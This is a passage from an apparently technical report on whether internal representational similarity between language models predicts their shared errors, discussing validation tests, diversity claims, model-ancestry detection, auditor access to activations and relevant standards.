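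Similarity between models' representations could help predict shared failures even if it doesn't cause them. If training on the same data makes representations more similar, an assessor who doesn't know what the models were trained on might be able to detect the shared data that way. But a similarity score would have to improve on predictions made from accuracy alone, which is easier to measure and also predicts shared errors. The score would also stop working if developers trained their models to lower it, because they could make the representations less similar without removing the cause of the shared failures.

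### The missing test

The direct test would compare calibrated similarity with chance-corrected joint errors, one pair of models at a time. No published study seems to have done this for language models, although a brief search of preprints could have missed one. It would involve the following steps:

1. Choose a large set of trained models with open weights from many developers, including pairs with similar accuracy.
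2. Measure similarity on unlabelled inputs that are separate from the test questions. Choose the metric and layers in advance, or repeat the whole search for the best layers in every shuffle used for calibration.
3. Record which test questions each model gets wrong. For each pair, compute the joint failure rate, error consistency, and the excess over what the difficulty of the questions would predict.
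4. Test whether more similar pairs share more errors after controlling for both models' accuracies and for whether they have the same developer.
5. Compare the result with simpler predictors, especially the pair's joint failures on a different set of questions.

Potter and colleagues came close to testing this in their study of language models playing games. They used both ordinary CKA and versions that correct for sample size, and their regressions allowed for the tendencies of individual models. But their outcomes were cooperation and novelty rather than errors. Giving the same 23 models questions with known answers would supply the missing data on errors.

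The number of models matters more than the number of pairs. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, but each model appears in 13 of them, so one unusual model can influence a large part of the result. The uncertainty calculation should therefore resample whole models, as Tieman and Markou did. With 38 models, they could distinguish an effect of about −0.2 from zero on fewer than half of their benchmarks. If internal similarity has a similar-sized effect, a test with 14 or 23 models could easily miss it.

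Even a clear correlation between similarity and joint failure would not show whether similar representations cause the failures or whether something else, such as shared training data, causes both. Finding out would take a second experiment, in which researchers train pairs of models on either the same data or different data, and in each case push their representations apart or pull them together. If joint failures depended on the data regardless of similarity, similarity would be only a symptom. If pairs trained on the same data failed together more often when their representations were more similar, the representations themselves would contribute. Researchers have already tried parts of this design, but mostly with small image classifiers. They would need to repeat it with language models and count the questions that both models get wrong.

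## Whether an internal metric could support a claim of diversity

People who combine language models have to choose them before anyone has tested whether internal similarity predicts joint failure. An assessor who calls a pair diverse should make a claim that someone else could check and find false. "These models are diverse" is too vague, because any two models differ in some way.

### What a diversity claim has to state

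A usable claim names the models and their versions, the task, the kind of input, what counts as a failure, and an upper limit on the joint failure rate with its uncertainty. For example:

> When model A (version 3) and model B (version 7) read the totals on English-language supplier invoices like those the company received in March, both give a wrong total on at most 1% of invoices, with 95% confidence.

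Suppose the assessor checked both models on 2,000 randomly chosen invoices from that month. Each model got 100 wrong, and both were wrong on 12. The measured joint failure rate is 0.6%, and its upper 95% limit is just under 1%. Independent failures would have overlapped on about five invoices, so the models did not fail independently, but B was still right on 88 of the 100 invoices that A got wrong. A company that compares the two answers would also want to know how many of the 12 pairs of wrong totals matched.

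| Part of the claim | Where it comes from | What a similarity score could add |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Developers' records | Signs that one model derives from the other |
| Task and inputs | A sample of real cases | A comparison on those cases before anyone has labelled them |
| Joint failure rate | Both models' answers to labelled cases | Nothing, because no formula converts a score into a failure rate |
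| Uncertainty | The number of labelled cases and how the assessor chose them | Nothing, because null calibration concerns chance similarity, not chance failures |
| Reasons to expect the same rate on new kinds of input | Tests on similar inputs | Possibly some support, if the score has predicted failures on new inputs before |

In *Mitigating potential deviations*, University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise developers not to assume that diverse components fail independently, and to base estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible. They also warn that retraining a network can introduce new faults even if its average performance improves, so a diversity claim should lapse when either model changes.

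### Warning and assurance

An assessor could treat a high calibrated similarity score as a reason to look for shared faults. Treating a low score as assurance that two models fail independently makes a much stronger claim. It is also riskier, because a mistaken assurance could leave shared faults undetected, whereas a false warning only leads to an unnecessary test.

Some evidence supports treating high similarity as a warning that two models may fail together. Adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models with similar representations, and several metrics could identify image classifiers that relied on the same artificial shortcut. But the warning is useful only if it doesn't apply to almost every pair of models.

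*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained language models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, none derived from another. Even with debiased CKA, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. Similarity beyond chance is therefore normal among trained language models. An assessor would learn more by comparing a pair's score with those of other pairs of similar ability than by checking whether it exceeds chance.

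Tang and colleagues also gave all seven models random weights. The average score fell to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike, although much of the similarity did not depend on training. *Convergence Without Understanding*, which used ordinary CKA, had found that training had the opposite effect. It also used different models and questions, so debiasing may not explain the whole disagreement.

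The evidence is against treating a low similarity score as assurance of diversity. Scores can fall without any change in behaviour, and the least similar pair in Potter and colleagues' study was two Gemma models from the same developer. When Wald and colleagues made the middle layers of two image classifiers almost completely dissimilar, the classifiers' error consistency was still about 0.45. Output-based measures have the same limitation. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, even the 20% of model pairs with the most different writing shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

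### How much a weak predictor helps

A score that cannot provide assurance might still help an assessor choose which pairs to test, even if dissimilarity correlated at 0.2 with how independently two models fail. That is about as strong as the association Tieman and Markou found for their output-based measure. Nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for internal similarity between language models.

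The assessor ranks all pairs by dissimilarity and keeps the top fifth. If dissimilarity follows a normal distribution, pairs in the top fifth are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If independence of failure is also normally distributed, the expected improvement in independence is

0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 standard deviations.

To see what this means for joint failures, suppose every model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the correlation between two models' errors averages 0.3 across all pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows what the assessor gains by choosing from the most dissimilar fifth of pairs.

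| Correlation of dissimilarity with independence | Improvement in standard deviations | Average error correlation of chosen pairs | Average joint failure rate | Chosen pairs that are less independent than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.68% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.54% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.34% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 1.14% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.2, choosing pairs by the metric lowers the joint failure rate by less than a tenth. Nearly two in five of the chosen pairs fail together more often than the average pair, so the assessor would still have to test them. The metric is therefore a poor basis for approving a pair, though it could be useful if the scores take almost no effort to compute.

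Ranking pairs by similarity would save work mainly when marking answers is expensive, for example when experts have to read long reports. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but the assessor needs to run each model only once on a labelled test to calculate all 190 joint failure rates. Collecting representations also takes one run per model.

### Detecting common ancestry

Internal comparison could be more useful for finding out whether one model derives from another. A developer may fine-tune or prune an existing model and release it under a new name, and a buyer might then pair it with the original. Partly for this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses using AI models to build and check software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. It also notes that in Ron and colleagues' experiment, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much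 as it would have if the models had failed independently. The improvement depended far more on the choice of models than on the programming language or prompt.

Whether CKA can detect ancestry is disputed. *REEF* (2024) used it to compare a model with its derivatives and with unrelated models, and reported average scores of 0.96 for the derivatives and 0.24 for the unrelated models. Tang and colleagues followed the same procedure with 14 other models, a base version and an instruction-trained version from each of seven model lines. After debiasing, the average was 0.80 for two versions of the same model and 0.65 for other pairs, and the two groups' scores overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own instruction-trained version but 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues count those two base models as unrelated because neither derives from the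 other. But both models come from the same developer and may share training data, which would matter to someone assessing whether they will fail together.

The result also depends on what CKA is used to compare. *AttnDiff* (2026) applied it to differences in a model's attention between prompts with conflicting meanings. On average, eleven derivatives scored 0.99 for similarity to the original model, and eight unrelated models scored 0.16. Tang and colleagues instead record how much each layer changes the representation, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. They report that this separates related models from unrelated ones better than several earlier methods.

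Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use information that CKA ignores, namely the order of the units. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special connection to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units in place, so a derived model's unit 17 still resembles the original's. The test works as follows:

1. Match each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the matched units are as similar as possible overall, using either their weights or their activations.
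2. Check whether the matches follow the original numbering.
3. Calculate how often so close a match in numbering would occur if every order were equally likely.

Of the 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. It worked even for Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a version that aligns the units first. The second version doesn't give exact probabilities, as the first does, but it can compare models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to make Llama 3.2-3B.

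If the test finds that two models are related, there is good reason to suspect shared faults, but if it finds no relation, we can't conclude much about whether they will fail together. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their starting weights were randomized separately, even if both learned from the same data or one learned to copy the other's outputs. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers would therefore count as independent of the teacher, though it might repeat many of the teacher's mistakes.

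Some ancestry tests don't need internal access. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses records of one model's training data, including the order of the documents, to test whether a second model is independent of the first. Its tests require either a lot of text from the second model or retraining several models, and developers may not want to disclose their training data.

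### Comparing models on unlabelled inputs

An assessor may have thousands of real cases and no correct answers for them. Representations are available for every case, but a single CKA score gives no indication of which cases to check. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, propose a separate score for each input:

score for input i = cosine similarity between row i of X's Gram matrix and row i of Y's.

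Each row describes how a model relates one input to all the others, so an input's score is high if both models relate it to the others similarly. In the earlier example of the square and the rectangle, all four inputs score about 0.78, the same as the CKA.

Kolling and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Most of the 10,000 test images scored highly, but about 710 scored below 0.85. The classifiers disagreed most often on these low-scoring images, most of which were misclassified by at least one classifier. Low scores could therefore help identify cases that a person should review.

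However, the assessor could find disagreements more simply by comparing the two models' answers. Cases where both models give the same wrong answer are the hardest to find, and the per-input score may be high for these, as CKA was in *Convergence Without Understanding* for problems that models failed together.

An alternative that needs no representations is to measure how surprising one model finds another's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model process the first model's answer and records the probability it gives to each token:

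cross-model perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens).

If the second model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.2. If the last probability is 0.1 instead, the perplexity rises to about 2.4, which suggests that the answer needs checking. This measure works for free text and can show uncertainty that a yes-or-no judgment would leave out. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, the second will give it a high probability, so the perplexity will be low.

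Per-input similarity may be more useful for detecting when a diversity claim no longer applies. Kolling and colleagues found that two models tend to represent inputs less similarly when those inputs are unlike their training data. Suppose the company in the earlier example begins to receive handwritten invoices, and the average per-input score falls well below its level on the original 2,000. The assessor would then have reason to label some of the new invoices and count joint failures again. A simpler check of the invoices, or of one model's representations, might detect the change just as well.

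### What validation would require

An assessor would need to know that a similarity score predicts joint failure between models like those in a diversity claim before using it as evidence for that claim. The direct test outlined earlier already includes null calibration, controls for accuracy and developer, and uncertainty calculated over models. Validation also requires researchers to fix the metric, layer and comparison inputs before they see which questions the models get wrong. They must then test the predictions on models that were not used to choose the metric, and check that adding the score improves on predictions from output similarity alone.

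Testing a metric on new models takes more models than one might expect. If researchers have 20 models and use 12 to choose a metric, those 12 make up 66 of the 190 pairs. Another 96 pairs combine one of the 12 with a new model, so they are not a clean test. The remaining 28 pairs come from only eight new models. With 40 models split in the same proportions, 120 pairs from 16 models would be left for the test.

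The choice of controls can also change the result. In Tieman and Markou's study, the correlation between their diversity measure and shared errors was −0.148 after controlling for accuracy alone, and −0.216 after also controlling for differences in meaning between the models' answers. The diversity measure and the difference in meaning correlated at 0.789, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers who tried several sets of controls and reported only the strongest result would exaggerate the metric's value.

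A study could meet all these conditions and find a correlation that is real but too weak to use. If an assessor wants to approve pairs that score below some threshold, the researchers should also report how many of those pairs exceed the acceptable joint failure rate.

### Access to activations

Anyone can calculate similarity scores for models with downloadable weights. For closed models, outsiders usually lack the activations, which are the values that units inside the network produce. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, which may include activations and token probabilities, and white-box access gives full access to the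 internals. External evaluators often get only black-box access, and some had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to weights, activations and gradients for a thorough examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described access beyond the black-box level as highly limited and dependent on developers' discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, piloted the first assessment from inside a developer in March 2026. Comparing two companies' models would require more than one such arrangement, because the assessor needs activations from both.

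The companies would not have to release their weights. To calculate linear CKA, each could run its model on the same inputs and give the assessor only the resulting Gram matrix. But a Gram matrix determines the representation of those inputs up to rotation, and with enough inputs it can reveal how many units the layer has. Charnock and colleagues list such architectural details among the information companies may want to protect. Lists of each input's nearest neighbours would reveal less. In either case, the assessor would have to trust that the data came from the model customers use, and that the company had not trained that model to look dissimilar.

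### Standards and regulators

No standard, regulator or laboratory appears to accept a measure of internal similarity as evidence that models are diverse. A search of standards on redundancy in machine learning and of European aviation guidance found no example, but it did not separately cover AI laboratories or financial regulators.

Existing documents treat diversity mainly as a matter of design and testing. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* includes redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its measures for controlling risk. A technical report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers which design differences can protect safety systems against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest varying the training data, model architecture and development tools, but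 still want evidence on how failures correlate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating model similarity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which can exempt it from independent external evaluation. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), it has no known differences that would materially increase the risk, and the developer foresees no materially different risk scenarios. The chapter does not require a comparison of representations, even though it requires developers to give evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate. The test also concerns whether the new model is as safe as the earlier one, so two models that make exactly the same mistakes could pass.
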